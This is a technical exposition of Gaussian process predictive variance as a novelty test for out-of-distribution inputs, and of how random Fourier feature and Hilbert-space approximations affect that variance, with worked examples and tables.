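# Fourier-feature approximations of Gaussian processes as tests for out-of-distribution inputs

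## Gaussian processes, their variance and the problem of novel inputs

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that gives a prediction for each input and a variance that measures how uncertain the prediction is. The variance is small near the training data and grows away from them, which makes it a natural test for inputs unlike anything in the training set. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large datasets, so practitioners often replace the GP with an approximation built from a fixed set of sine and cosine functions. Such an approximation can predict well but give a poor variance. Whether the variance still separates familiar inputs from novel ones depends on settings such as the number of sine and cosine functions, the noise level and the distance over which the modelled function varies.

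Tests for novel inputs are needed whenever a trained model goes into use, because a person or another program has to decide whether to act on each output. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how long a bearing will last, such as 120 weeks plus or minus 15. A maintenance engineer can plan around that margin only if it widens for a bearing that has run under conditions missing from the training records. Inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs are called out of distribution (OOD), and neural networks tend to make large errors on them. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives as a reason for detecting OOD inputs that one such error in an automated system can feed into the next decision.

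A cancer detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals will eventually receive slides from another. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) compares several classifiers in that situation. All did reasonably well on a benchmark that resembled their training data. On slides from an unseen hospital, however, the probabilities from one approximate GP matched the outcomes much worse than those from another method, which relied on random sampling. The first method replaces the exact answer with a simpler Gaussian one, and methods of this type tend to underestimate variance. That may explain its worse result, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

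### A distribution over functions

A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This is the definition in *Regression*, the second chapter of the standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). To specify a GP one needs a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before any data arrive. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

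k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²)

The lengthscale l sets how far apart two inputs must be before their function values are nearly unrelated. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. With this kernel, the prior variance, which is the function's variance before any data are observed, is 1 at every input. A constant factor in front of the exponential would change it.

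Observations usually carry noise. Suppose that each observed output is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². The covariance matrix of n observations is then K + s²I, where K holds the kernel's values for all pairs of training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The observations and the unknown value f(x) at a new input x are jointly Gaussian, so the usual rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another gives the mean and variance of f(x):

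mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of observed outputs and k(x) is the list of n covariances between the new input and the training inputs. The predictive variance v(x) is the uncertainty about the function at x that remains after seeing the data. It equals the prior variance minus the reduction due to the observations. For an input far from every training point, all n covariances are close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and v(x) is close to the prior variance. Nemani and colleagues call this property distance awareness. They also remark that engineers, who have used GPs since the early 2000s as fast substitutes for computationally demanding simulations, typically use the variance to choose where to run the next simulation, not to detect OOD inputs.

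The variance of a new measurement at x is v(x) + s², where v(x) is the uncertainty about the underlying function. The s² term is irreducible, meaning that more data of the same quality would not shrink it. A novelty test needs v(x), the uncertainty that more data near x would remove.

The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. *Regression* notes this as a general property of Gaussian distributions. A test based on the variance therefore responds only to where inputs lie. If a machine starts to behave differently at settings it has visited many times before, the GP's variance at those settings stays low and the test does not detect the change.

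The outputs do affect the variance indirectly, because users normally fit l and s² to them. In a textbook example, Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then imposed a wrong lengthscale and refitted the other parameters. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, so almost all the variation in the data was fitted as signal, and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data points. With a lengthscale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the same data were fitted as a slowly varying function with a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs under each setting, was clearly higher for the true values. So the data can correct a bad lengthscale, at least in one dimension with a well-specified model.

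### One training point

With a single observation the matrix K + s²I is just the number 1 + s², and one can do the whole calculation by hand. Take the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and set s² = 0.01. The covariance between the training input and a new input at distance r is exp(−r²/2l²). Squaring it removes the 2, and the variance becomes

v(r) = 1 − exp(−r²/l²) / 1.01

At the training point this is about 0.01, roughly the noise variance. It is 0.23 at half a lengthscale, 0.64 at one and 0.98 at two. From three onwards it is within about 0.0001 of 1, so inputs three and three hundred lengthscales away get practically the same score. The score can be used to flag both as unfamiliar, but not to determine which is more unfamiliar.

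The formula measures distance in lengthscales, so the variance at an input depends on a parameter that someone fitted or guessed. An input 0.6 units from the training point has a variance of 0.31 if the lengthscale is 1, 0.98 if it is 0.3, and 0.05 if it is 3. The same input can therefore appear fairly familiar, wholly novel or almost a repeat. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) illustrates the effect of a short lengthscale with a small dataset. At a lengthscale of 0.3, the model falls back to its prior almost everywhere except right beside the observations. The variance is then high for nearly every test input, including familiar ones, so it does little to distinguish them from novel inputs.

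If the same training input occurs n times, the 1/1.01 in the formula becomes n/(n + 0.01). One lengthscale away, the variance drops from 0.636 with one observation to 0.632 with ten thousand, and further repeats cannot take it below 0.632. Under the exact GP, more data at one input determine the function there but give almost no information about the rest of the input space. A good approximation has to preserve this behaviour.

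### Ranking and calibration

People want the variance to rank novel inputs above familiar ones. They also want it to be calibrated, meaning that the predicted uncertainty agrees with the actual error. A model can do well at either ranking or calibration and badly at the other.

Tests of ranking usually treat one dataset as familiar and others as novel. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, divides the novel sets into near and far. Near-OOD images differ from the training images only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different domain. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lists handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far. The same division exists for the larger ImageNet collection, where *Recent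 Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes it in terms of semantic similarity to the training set.

This division is based on meaning, whereas a GP measures distance in whatever space its kernel acts on, and the two may not match. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a further category, images of the familiar classes under changed conditions. By that benchmark's standard, an ideal system handles the changed conditions and flags only new classes. A variance that depends only on distance cannot tell these two cases apart. It is also debatable whether it should, because the slides from the unseen hospital show the same disease under new conditions, and a warning there would have been welcome.

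Ranking is usually scored by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. (*Combine and Conquer* (2024) gives the same definition with the order reversed, for scores that measure confidence.) Many papers also report the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones, which describes a single threshold, while the AUROC averages over all of them.

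We can calculate an AUROC by hand for the one-point example. Suppose three familiar test inputs lie at distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 lengthscales, with variances 0.01, 0.23 and 0.64, and two novel inputs lie at 0.75 and 2 lengthscales, with variances 0.44 and 0.98. Of the six pairs of one novel and one familiar input, the novel input has the higher variance in all except 0.44 against 0.64, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

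Dividing every variance by 100 leaves their order unchanged and the AUROC at 0.83. The formula in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) uses scores only by comparing them with thresholds, so any rescaling that keeps their order gives the same result. The stated uncertainties, however, are now badly wrong. At the farthest input, the standard deviation falls from 0.99 to 0.099, so an error of 1, which was about one standard deviation before, is now about ten.

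Calibration tests are designed to catch this. A simple one for regression divides each error on held-out data by the standard deviation the model predicted for that point. *Microstructure-based Variational Neural Networks for Robust Uncertainty Quantification in Materials Digital Twins* (2025) uses a version of this test for predictions with several components. If the model is calibrated and the data are close to Gaussian, the ratios follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example above, the ratios would be ten times too large.

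The common measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model gives a group of images 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.10. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) prefers the ECE to other popular scores, such as the log-likelihood, because those mix calibration with accuracy. But a classifier that gives every image the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is useless for picking out strange inputs.

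Even an exactly computed GP can be miscalibrated, because its kernel may not suit the function. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) corrects the GP's predictive distributions with leave-one-out residuals, the errors the model makes on each training point when it predicts that point from all the others. Such corrections often take little computation, and a single constant may be enough if all the variances are off by the same factor. But they are based on data from the familiar distribution, and those data do not show whether the same correction holds for novel inputs.

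The system in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts how a person near a robot will move. It sets the size of the predicted regions from a held-out calibration set, on the grounds that the true errors do not follow the Gaussian with the predicted covariance. It handles out-of-distribution inputs separately. For novelty detection, a variance that no longer ranks inputs correctly is a more serious failure than one of the wrong size, because multiplying by a constant can correct the size but no rescaling can restore the order.

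### Why the exact calculation is expensive

Both formulas for the exact GP contain the inverse of an n × n matrix. Direct methods need time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². In practice one factorises the matrix once, which takes n³/6 operations according to *Regression*, plus a further n²/2 for the variance at each new input. *Practical Hilbert space approximate Bayesian Gaussian processes for probabilistic programming* (Riutort-Mayol, Bürkner and colleagues, 2020) puts the practical limit at a few tens of thousands of observations. Rasmussen and Williams met this limit in their main example, learning the forces in a robot arm from its positions, speeds and accelerations. It had 44,484 training cases, so they used an approximation built from 4,096 of them.

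The limit has risen since then. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, solves the equations with iterative methods that never form the inverse, and reaches datasets of up to five million examples when the data have a suitable grid-like structure. But the computation per input still matters for a novelty test, because a deployed model needs a variance for each input as it arrives, and in the standard formulation each new input requires solving a new system of n equations.

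### Sines and cosines in place of the kernel

The approximation by sines and cosines starts from Bochner's theorem. It applies to stationary kernels, those that depend only on the difference x − x′, and it identifies each of them with the Fourier transform of a positive measure over frequencies. In plainer words, every such kernel is a mixture of cosine waves with non-negative weights. If the prior variance is 1 the weights form a probability density p(ω), and

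k(x − x′) = ∫ p(ω) exp(iωᵀ(x − x′)) dω = E[cos ωᵀ(x − x′)]

where E is the average over frequencies ω drawn from p. Up to a constant factor that depends on convention, p is the kernel's spectral density, which gives the prior variance that each frequency carries. For the squared exponential kernel it is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/l, so a short lengthscale puts more of the variance into fast waves.

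An average over a distribution can be estimated from samples. Draw m/2 frequencies from p and map each input to a list of m numbers:

φ(x) = √(2/m) · (cos ω₁ᵀx, sin ω₁ᵀx, …, cos ωₘ⸝₂ᵀx, sin ωₘ⸝₂ᵀx)

Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is the average of cos ωᵀ(x − x′) over the drawn frequencies, which is an unbiased estimate of the kernel. The components of φ are called random Fourier features (RFF). Lin credits the idea to Rahimi and Recht and describes a variant with one cosine and a random phase per frequency. The version used here, with a sine and a cosine per frequency, has lower variance. Riutort-Mayol and colleagues study a related method that replaces the random draws with fixed sine functions on a bounded domain.

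With these features the GP turns into Bayesian linear regression. The function is a weighted sum f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, and the m weights w have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1. Stack the features of the n training inputs into an n × m matrix Φ. After the data, the weights have covariance (I + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹, and the predictive variance is

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹ φ(x)

*Regression* shows that this expression is identical to the earlier one with the n × n matrix once φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) replaces the kernel. The algebra therefore introduces no further error, and one can use whichever matrix is smaller.

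The new form also shows what makes an input novel. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has m perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the sum of the squared components of the training feature vectors along it. The data reduce the uncertainty along that direction from 1 to 1/(1 + λ/s²). With s² = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 reduces it to about 0.01. An input gets a high variance only if its feature vector lies largely along directions in which the training feature vectors have very small components.

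With a single training point, the approximation is very accurate. The feature vector of every input has length exactly 1, and the variance at a test input is 1 − q²/1.01, where q is the estimated kernel value between the test input and the training point. Far from the training point, q should be zero, but with m features it is typically off by about 1/√m, or 0.03 for m = 1,024. q² is then about 0.001, so the variance is about 0.999, compared with 1 for the exact GP.

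The savings are large when m is much smaller than n. Building ΦᵀΦ takes about n·m² operations in one pass through the data, inverting it takes about m³ more, and each new variance then takes about m². For 50,000 training inputs, the size of the CIFAR-100 training set, and 1,024 features, the orders of magnitude compare as follows, with eight bytes per stored number:

| | Exact GP, n = 50,000 | m = 1,024 features |
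|---|---|---|
| Operations for training | about 10¹⁴ | about 5·10¹⁰ |
| Stored matrix | 20 GB | 8 MB |
| Operations for one variance | about 2.5·10⁹ | about 10⁶ |

The features cut the training work by a factor of more than two thousand, and the matrix the deployed model must keep fits easily on a phone. But all observations share the same 1,024 directions, however many arrive. Once the data cover all of these directions, the variance can collapse even far from any training point, which specialists call variance starvation.

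## Random Fourier features when data outnumber features

Rahimi and Recht proposed random Fourier features in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to speed up kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing each new input with the training inputs through a kernel. They fitted a linear model to the features by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

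Ridge regression on random Fourier features predicted well on most of the five datasets. On census data with 18,000 training examples, 500 frequencies gave an error of 5% after 36 seconds of computation, compared with 9% after 13 minutes for an exact support vector machine. On a dataset of forest cover types with 522,000 examples, however, even 5,000 frequencies left an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Every dataset had at least ten times as many examples as features. The features save the most computation when examples far outnumber them, but their variance is also least reliable then. The experiments could not test the variance because ridge regression does not produce one.

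Ridge regression with a penalty of s² finds the same weights as the mean of the Bayesian linear regression described above, so the variance formula can be added to it. *Sparse Spectrum Gaussian Process Regression* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2010) developed a GP of this kind, which keeps a finite set of frequencies from the kernel's spectrum and adjusts them to fit the data. Its prior is always stationary, so the function has the same prior variance at every input. Any difference in predictive variance between two inputs therefore comes from the training data, as a novelty test requires.

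### The experiment with 1,000 features

Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2018) showed in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* how the approximation gets worse as data accumulate. They studied Bayesian optimisation, in which a program searches for the maximum of an unknown function and uses the GP's variance to decide which inputs to try next. They drew a function from a one-dimensional GP with the squared exponential kernel, sampled it between −10 and 0.5, and approximated the GP with 1,000 Fourier features.

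The approximate GP's confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, worse with 1,000, and very narrow compared with the size of the predictions with 5,000. The exact GP gave proper bounds from the same 5,000 observations. Near the data, the approximate predictions remained fairly good throughout. Wang and colleagues named the narrowing of the bounds "variance starvation" and consider it serious once the number of observations approaches or exceeds the number of features. Antorán Cabiscol shows the same effect with 5,000 tightly packed points and 500 features. He advises against computing the posterior from random features, because a good approximation often needs far more features than observations.

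Wang and colleagues define starvation as a variance that is too small relative to the mean. Far from the data, the mean of the exact GP returns to zero, but the mean of a finite sum of sines and cosines can swing well beyond the observed values, while its variance can never exceed the prior value of 1. The bounds can therefore be much too narrow even where the variance has hardly fallen. For novelty detection, a test that uses only the variance is unaffected by these swings in the mean, but it fails if the variance itself falls, which can be predicted by calculation.

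### Waves do not fade with distance

With a single frequency ω, the features are cos ωx and sin ωx, so m = 2. If 20 training points are spread evenly over one period and s² = 0.1, the squared cosines and the squared sines each sum to 10, and the products of the two sum to 0. Both eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are therefore 10, and the weight variance in each direction drops from 1 to 1/(1 + 10/0.1) = 1/101. Since every feature vector has length 1, the variance at every x is also 1/101, or about 0.01. An input a million periods away therefore gets the same score as a training input, and the AUROC is 0.5.

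This happens because a wave has the same amplitude everywhere, so observations that determine its amplitude and phase in one place determine them at every distance. Rahimi and Recht also proposed random binning features, which do not have this property. These features divide the input space into randomly placed grid cells and record which cell an input falls into. An input far from all the training points shares no cell with any of them, so its variance stays at the prior value. Binning features had an error of only 2.2% on the forest data, but they cannot reproduce the squared exponential kernel.

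The one-frequency example extends to any number of features. Each of the n training feature vectors has length 1, so the m eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ add up to n. In the idealised case where the data cover all m directions equally, every eigenvalue is n/m, and the variance at every input is

v = 1 / (1 + n/(m·s²))

| Noise variance s² | n = m | n = 5m | n = 50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
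| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.020 |

The noise variance s² matters as much as the amount of data. With as many observations as features, half the prior variance remains when s² = 1, but only 1% when s² = 0.01.

Real data cover some directions much more than others. In that case we can average the variance over a long stretch of remote inputs. Over such a stretch, the squared component of φ(x) along any fixed direction averages 1/m, so each direction contributes equally:

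average variance of remote inputs = (1/m) Σ 1/(1 + λⱼ/s²) = 1 − u/m

where u = Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + s²)

The quantity u, called the effective dimension, counts the directions that the data determine well. An eigenvalue far above the noise variance adds about 1, and one far below it adds about 0. In the example with one frequency, u is 1.98 out of 2.

Since u cannot exceed n, 100 observations and 1,000 features leave an average remote variance of at least 0.9, whatever the kernel or the noise. With more observations than features, this guarantee no longer holds, but the variance need not collapse. For example, ten thousand copies of one observation give ΦᵀΦ a single nonzero eigenvalue, so u stays below 1. Comparing n with m is therefore a rule of thumb, and whether the variance collapses depends on how many eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are large relative to s².

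We can roughly estimate u for the squared exponential kernel. With data spread over a range of length T, two waves can be distinguished only if their frequencies differ by about 2π/T, and the kernel has nearly all its variance at frequencies below 3/l. That leaves about T/l distinguishable sines and cosines, one for each lengthscale in the range, or perhaps twice as many if the noise is low. In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, the observed range is 10.5 units long, so at a lengthscale of 1 even 5,000 observations would use up only 10 to 20 of the 1,000 directions. The average remote variance would stay near 0.98, and the narrow bounds would come mainly from the mean. With this many features in one dimension, the variance itself would collapse only if the range contained many hundreds of lengthscales.

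The number of directions the data use up can multiply with each added input variable. If the data fill a region ten lengthscales wide in every dimension, they use up about 10 directions with one input variable, up to 100 with two and up to 1,000 with three, so three input variables can be enough to exhaust 1,000 features. Halving the lengthscale also increases the count, by a factor of eight in three dimensions.

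### Spurious correlations

The same collapse can be derived from errors in the kernel. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, calculated how far the estimated kernel value for a pair of inputs typically lies from the true one. For features that pair a sine and a cosine at each frequency, the variance of the estimate at separation Δ is

(1/m) · [1 + k(2Δ) − 2k(Δ)²]

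The variant with one cosine and a random phase per frequency has twice as many frequencies for the same m, but the phases add noise of their own, and the variance becomes

(1/m) · [1 + ½k(2Δ) − k(Δ)²]

For the squared exponential kernel and m = 1,024, the typical errors, expressed as standard deviations, are as follows:

| Separation in lengthscales | True kernel value | Error, sine–cosine pairs | Error, random phases |
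|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| very large | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The paired version is never worse for this kernel, and it is much better for inputs that lie close together. With random phases, even the prior variance fluctuates by about 2% from one input to the next, for reasons unrelated to the training data. Sutherland and Schneider found that, of the first 100 papers citing Rahimi and Recht, 15 used the paired version, 14 used random phases, 28 did not specify, and none mentioned that there was a choice. All three software libraries they knew of, including the popular scikit-learn, used random phases at the time.

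The choice makes no difference for inputs far from the data. In both versions, a distant input has a spurious correlation of about 1/√m with each training point, and a single point lowers the variance by only about 0.001. If there are 100 training points, each several lengthscales from the others, they are nearly uncorrelated, so their reductions add up to about 0.1. With 1,000 such points, the sum approaches the whole prior variance.

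If the 100 points are copies of a single point, they all have the same spurious correlation with the distant input, and together they lower its variance by only 0.001. This agrees with the formula 1 − u/m, where u measures how much separate information the training points provide. Spurious correlations accumulate only to that extent.

### What the theory guarantees

Rahimi and Recht proved that, with enough features, the kernel error is very likely to stay below any chosen limit for all pairs of inputs in a bounded region. Sutherland and Schneider tightened the bound, but for one input dimension, a squared exponential kernel and a region 20 lengthscales wide, it still requires about 11,500 features to keep all errors below 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 1.3 million to keep them below 0.01. Fewer features usually suffice in practice.

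The restriction to a bounded region is awkward for a novelty test, which has to handle inputs from outside any region chosen beforehand. It also reflects a real limitation of the approximation. Gal and Turner (2015), in *Improving the Gaussian Process Sparse Spectrum Approximation by Representing Uncertainty*, list periodicity among the theoretical limitations of the sparse spectrum GP, because its covariance is a finite sum of cosines. With one frequency, an input one period from a training point has exactly the same features. The features still nearly repeat when there are hundreds of unrelated frequencies, but at distances too large to matter in practice.

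A more serious gap lies between the kernel and the variance. As the example with 100 points showed, errors of 0.03 in individual kernel values can add up to a substantial error in the variance. Daskalakis, Dellaportas and Panos, in *How Good are Low-Rank Approximations in Gaussian Process Regression?*, therefore set out to bound the error in the GP's predictions directly. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. For the squared exponential kernel, and for Fourier features drawn from a modified frequency distribution, they proved that the divergence between the exact and the approximate distribution of n observations is at most εn with probability 1 − δ, if the number of features is at least of the order of

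(Rᴰ/ε²) · (log(n/s²))²ᴰ · log(n/δ)

Here D is the number of input dimensions and R is the width of the data, measured in units of about six lengthscales. The factor Rᴰ grows with dimension in the same way as the estimate of u above. The logarithmic factor is also large, at about 240 in one dimension and 57,000 in two for 50,000 observations and s² = 0.01.

Daskalakis and colleagues use this result to derive a bound on the predictive covariance, which a novelty test needs. The bound requires the test inputs to lie within the same width R as the training inputs. It is also tight only if the total divergence εn is small, so ε must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The factor 1/ε² then grows as n², and the required number of features exceeds the number of observations. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their result for Fourier features is effective only if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.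 The proof that the variance converges therefore gives no practical assurance when observations greatly outnumber features. Their bound for an approximation that uses the kernel's leading eigenfunctions instead of random waves does not have this problem.

They also compared the methods on seven standard datasets with between 15,000 and 391,000 training examples. They scored each method by its negative log predictive density, which penalises both wrong predictions and misstated uncertainty, so lower is better. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, 300 Fourier features scored 0.72, the eigenfunction method scored −0.01, and a sparse GP, which summarises the training data by a small set of representative points, scored 0.01. On a road dataset with only three input variables, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.82 respectively. In every test the held-out examples were a random tenth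 of the same dataset, so good scores show that the uncertainty was adequate for familiar inputs, even with over a thousand observations per feature, but not whether it would be adequate for novel ones.

### Learned lengthscales come out too short

So far the lengthscale and the noise variance have been fixed. Users who fit them with random features maximise an approximation to the marginal likelihood. Potapczynski, Wu and colleagues proved in *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) that this approximation is biased in a consistent direction.

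Two terms of the log marginal likelihood depend on the kernel. The first, yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, is large when the model fits the data badly. The second, log det(K + s²I), is large for flexible models and so penalizes complexity. Random features estimate the matrix K + s²I without bias, but they bias both terms. On average, they overestimate the misfit because the inverse is convex, and underestimate the penalty because the log determinant is concave. Fitting therefore puts too much weight on matching the data relative to simplicity, and tends to choose a lengthscale that is too short. Both biases shrink only in proportion to 1/m.

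Potapczynski and colleagues confirmed the tendency on a toy problem, a sine wave with growing amplitude, where they fitted only the lengthscale. The fitted lengthscale was too short, and the error shrank slowly as they added features. On a real dataset, training with 700 features gave a worse lengthscale and noise variance than the exact GP. A version with the bias removed gave values close to those of the exact GP, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as long to converge, and they judged it impractical.

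Gal and Turner removed five segments from a record of solar irradiance and fitted an exact GP and several approximations, most with 50 features, to the rest. The exact GP learned a lengthscale of 4. The sparse spectrum GP learned 0.97 and random features 1.66, which Gal and Turner attributed to the optimiser getting stuck in a local optimum. In the gaps, where they had no training data, both approximations predicted rapid oscillations with high confidence. Their typical errors there were 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the exact GP.

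In a further run, Gal and Turner used 500 random features but kept the lengthscale at its starting value of 1. The training error fell to 0.04 but the error in the gaps rose to 0.76, so adding features did not compensate for a poor lengthscale. These gaps are a small novelty test, although Gal and Turner judged the model's confidence by eye and did not compute an AUROC.

A short lengthscale raises the variance of the exact GP. With random features it also raises u, because more of the drawn waves become distinguishable within the range of the data, and the variance far from the data then falls. The bias in fitting therefore pushes the model towards settings where its variance is least useful, and does so more strongly when there are few features.

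### Settings in which the variance can be used

A trained model already contains what is needed to measure the damage. The sum of the diagonal entries of (I + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹, divided by m, is exactly the average variance of remote inputs, 1 − u/m. The average variance over the training inputs also has a simple form, s²u/n. One can compute both without a single OOD example. For 1,024 features, 50,000 observations and s² = 0.1, they compare as follows:

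| Directions used up, u | Average variance, remote inputs | Average variance, training inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 4,500 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.0010 | 510 |
| 900 | 0.12 | 0.0018 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.0020 | 12 |
| 1,022 (equal coverage) | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 1 |

The predictive variance becomes poorly calibrated long before it stops ranking remote inputs above training inputs. With 900 of the 1,024 directions used up, the average remote variance is only about an eighth of what the exact GP would give, but it is still 67 times the variance of a typical training input, so a threshold between the two would work. The ranking fails only when the data have used up nearly every direction. However, when few free directions remain, an individual novel input may have little of its feature vector along them and so receive a low variance. Inputs just outside the training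 data have a lower variance than remote ones even under the exact GP, so they are the first to become hard to distinguish from familiar inputs.

For the variance to be close to that of the exact GP, u should be at most about a tenth of m. Using ten times as many features as observations always achieves this, but the approximation then takes more computation than the exact GP. The features are therefore worthwhile only if the data are plentiful and use up few directions. This holds for functions of one or two variables that vary slowly over the range of the data, and for high-dimensional inputs that lie close to a low-dimensional surface. A higher noise variance also helps if the data really are that noisy. Raising s² above the actual noise level would restore some of the variance but also smooth the predictions.

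The best way to fit the lengthscale and noise variance is with an exact GP on a subset of the data, because this avoids the bias of the approximate likelihood. If u is still close to m afterwards, one can add features or switch to another method, such as one that uses random features only for the prior and conditions on the data exactly.

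## The Hilbert-space approximation in one dimension

Randomly drawn frequencies leave gaps in some parts of a kernel's spectrum and near-duplicates in others. In *Hilbert Space Methods for Reduced-Rank Gaussian Process Regression*, Solin and Särkkä (2014) replaced the random draws with evenly spaced frequencies, a method called the Hilbert-space approximation (HSGP). Waxman and Djurić (2024), in *Dynamic Online Ensembles of Basis Expansions*, describe it as computing the integral in Bochner's theorem on a regular grid instead of by random sampling. With one or two input variables, the grid needs far fewer functions than random sampling does for the same accuracy. But the approximation works only on a bounded domain that the user chooses beforehand, and its variance is wrong near the edge of that domain and beyond it.

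### Sine functions on a bounded domain

The derivation starts from the effect of a kernel on a wave. The integral ∫ k(x − x′) h(x′) dx′ gives a smoothed version of the function h. If h is a sine wave of frequency ω, smoothing changes only its height, so the result is the same wave multiplied by a number g(ω). This number is the spectral density, which in the convention of Solin and Särkkä is 2π times the p(ω) used above. For the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1,

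g(ω) = √(2π) · l · exp(−l²ω²/2)

The negative Laplace operator, which in one dimension is minus the second derivative, also returns the same wave, multiplied by ω². The waves are eigenfunctions of both this operator and the kernel's smoothing operation, so a wave with eigenvalue ω² under the first has eigenvalue g(ω) under the second. Solin and Särkkä justify this step by expanding g in powers of ω², which turns the smoothing operation into a sum of powers of the negative Laplace operator.

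On the whole line, waves of every frequency qualify. To get a list they can count, Solin and Särkkä restrict x to a domain from −L to L and require every function to be zero at both ends. Only waves that fit a whole number of half-waves into the domain meet this condition, like the vibrations of a string fixed at both ends:

φⱼ(x) = (1/√L) · sin(ωⱼ(x + L)), with ωⱼ = πj/(2L) and j = 1, 2, 3, …

The approximate kernel keeps the first m of these functions and weights each by the spectral density at its frequency:

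k(x, x′) ≈ Σ g(ωⱼ) φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′)

Equivalently, the function is a sum f(x) = Σ wⱼφⱼ(x) with independent Gaussian weights, and wⱼ has prior variance g(ωⱼ). The model is again a Bayesian linear regression. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of the values g(ωⱼ), the predictive variance is

v(x) = s² φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + s²Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ φ(x)

For example, if L = 1.5 and l = 0.3, the frequencies are 1.05, 2.09, 3.14 and so on. The prior variance of the weight is 0.72 for the first function, 0.22 for the fifth and 0.005 for the tenth. The first ten functions account for 99.9% of the total prior variance of the weights.

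The lengthscale affects only these prior variances, not the sines. A program can therefore compute ΦᵀΦ once, in about n·m² operations, and then try each new lengthscale in about m³ operations. With random Fourier features, a new lengthscale changes every frequency, so the program has to recompute the features for all the data. Being able to reuse ΦᵀΦ helps explain why the Hilbert-space method is still used. *Modeling Temporal scRNA-seq Data with Latent Gaussian Process and Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, applies it to measurements of gene activity in single cells.

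Solin and Särkkä proved that the error in the kernel is at most

C/L + (2/π) ∫ g(ω) dω, integrated over all frequencies above ωₘ

where C is a constant. The first term comes from the edges of the domain and the second from the frequencies left out. Both vanish if L grows and m grows faster than L. The GP formulas use only kernel values, so the predictive mean and variance then converge as well. The theorem assumes that all training and test inputs lie strictly inside the domain.

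For a domain with L = 2.5, a lengthscale of 0.3 and 15 functions, the second term is about 0.01, whereas the typical error with 1,024 random features was 0.03. Solin and Särkkä saw a similar advantage in a simulation with 256 data points and a lengthscale of 0.1. Their method's scores matched those of the exact GP with about 20 or more functions, while 32 random features were too few to match the exact GP.

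### How many functions and how wide a domain

Riutort-Mayol and colleagues examined how the accuracy depends on m and the width of the domain. They write L = c·S, where S is the half-range of the data and c is the boundary factor. Their main example has S = 1 and uses noisy observations of a function drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, a lengthscale of 0.3 and a prior variance of 1.

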